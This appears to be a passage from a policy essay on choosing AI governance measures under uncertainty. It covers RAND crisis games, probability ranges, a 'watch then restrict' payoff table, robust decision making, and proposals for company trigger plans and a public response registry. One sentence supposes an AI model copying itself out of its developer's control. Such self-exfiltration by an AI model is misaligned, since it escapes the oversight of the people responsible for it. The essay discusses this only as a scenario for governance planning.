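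Games can test governments in a similar way. Between April 2025 and May 2026, RAND ran 26 two-hour games in which former officials, business leaders and others responded to an imaginary economic crisis caused by AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players in nearly every game warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond. This agreement is useful evidence that the programmes are weak, but it doesn't show that a crisis is likely, because RAND put one into every game.

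### Ranges of probability

Analysts who cannot justify a single probability can still use a range of probabilities and keep only the conclusions that hold throughout it. This works well when the whole range lies on one side of the break-even point.

In the table of AI policies, the probability of catastrophe above which restricting is better depends on how likely a boom is compared with mild progress. This threshold is 0.43% if every future without a catastrophe is mild, and 1.7% if every such future is a boom. Whatever the chance of a boom, restricting is therefore better for someone who puts the probability of catastrophe anywhere between 2% and 10%, and proceeding is better for someone who puts it anywhere between 0.01% and 0.3%.

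The range doesn't settle the choice if it includes the break-even point. Suppose the range for this invented catastrophe runs from 0.38% to 3%, the two medians from the 2022 tournament. Proceeding is better at 0.38%, and restricting is better at 3%. For such cases, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a cautious rule in 1989: judge each option by its lowest expected value in the range. Here the lowest values are at 3%, so the rule amounts to believing the most pessimistic forecast, and whoever sets the upper limit determines the decision.

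A better response is often to look for another option. Suppose the government proceeds but watches for warning signs, and restricts AI if they appear. Assume that the warning comes in time in 80% of catastrophes, and that there is a false alarm in 10% of other futures. The average results are then:

| | Mild progress | Boom | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +5 | +20 | −1,000 |
| Watch, then restrict if warned | +4.7 | +18.8 | −440 |
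| Restrict now | +2 | +8 | −300 |

If mild progress and a boom are equally likely, watching has the highest expected value whenever the probability of catastrophe is between about 0.13% and 4.6%. The typical superforecaster and the typical AI expert could both support watching, although their estimates of that probability differ eightfold. Restricting at once would still be the best option under maximin and minimax regret, because both rules depend only on the catastrophe scenario.

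The result depends on how often warnings come in time. If they do in only 20% of catastrophes, watching is best only when the probability of catastrophe is between 0.53% and 1.2%, and neither the superforecaster nor the expert would choose it. For policies like this, research on how much warning people would get may be more useful than another survey about the probability of catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from a range of probabilities, with zero at the bottom, when they call for policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Such policies are easy to choose where they exist, but the requirement is too strict as a general test. Fire insurance fails it, and so does monitoring for warning signs, because false alarms do harm and monitoring would have no benefit if catastrophe were impossible.

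### Use in AI governance

Governments have adopted the simplest of these ideas, planning for more than one future. NewsGhana's *IMF Warns Governments Not to Lock Policy on Single AI Outlook* reports that Bo Li, a deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, urged governments in April 2026 not to tie policy to one view of how capable AI will be or how fast it will spread. Li offered one scenario of gradual adoption and one of rapid adoption, and wanted officials to also consider unlikely but serious risks. The British government's updated *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June, describes possible futures without predicting which will happen, according to Financial Express' *AI and 2030*.

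Full robust decision making is much rarer. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes software that would test AI policies against tens of thousands of simulated futures, and notes that its author knew of nobody doing this yet. One obstacle is the number of combinations. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield, in which a handful of uncertain factors could combine in 486 ways. They examined most of the factors one at a time, which can miss important interactions. For example, the early arrival of very capable AI might be welcome if the AI is easy to make safe and disastrous if it isn't. A study by Kilian and colleagues had 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations. They used experts' forecasts to reduce these to four scenarios, so the study still depended on judgements about likelihood.

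A computer can run 15 million cases, but only with a model of how each policy would work in each case. The water agency had one, based on decades of experience with rain, pipes and prices. Nobody has a comparable model of how an international agreement or a licensing law would affect advanced AI. Without one, thousands of simulated futures may be only different combinations of the same few guesses.

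Adaptive plans are more common. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to act early, scale up their response and change course as conditions change. Leading AI companies' safety policies already contain triggers, such as a rule requiring stronger safeguards for models with certain dangerous abilities. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, objects that each company's triggers mainly cover its own models and don't fit some cases. For example, it is unclear who would do what if a model copied itself out of the company's control but failed to improve itself.

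Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. An authority would publish a set of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do and what would trigger it. The authority could then look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to act first. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The registry doesn't require agreement on how likely the scenarios are, although the panel that chooses them would have a great deal of influence.

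All such plans need signs that are visible early enough to act on. According to the proposal for simulation software, governments and companies have reasons to keep the most important information secret, so a warning may reach outsiders only when it is time to act. In that case, a plan to watch and respond offers little more protection than proceeding, and any preparations have to come before the warning.
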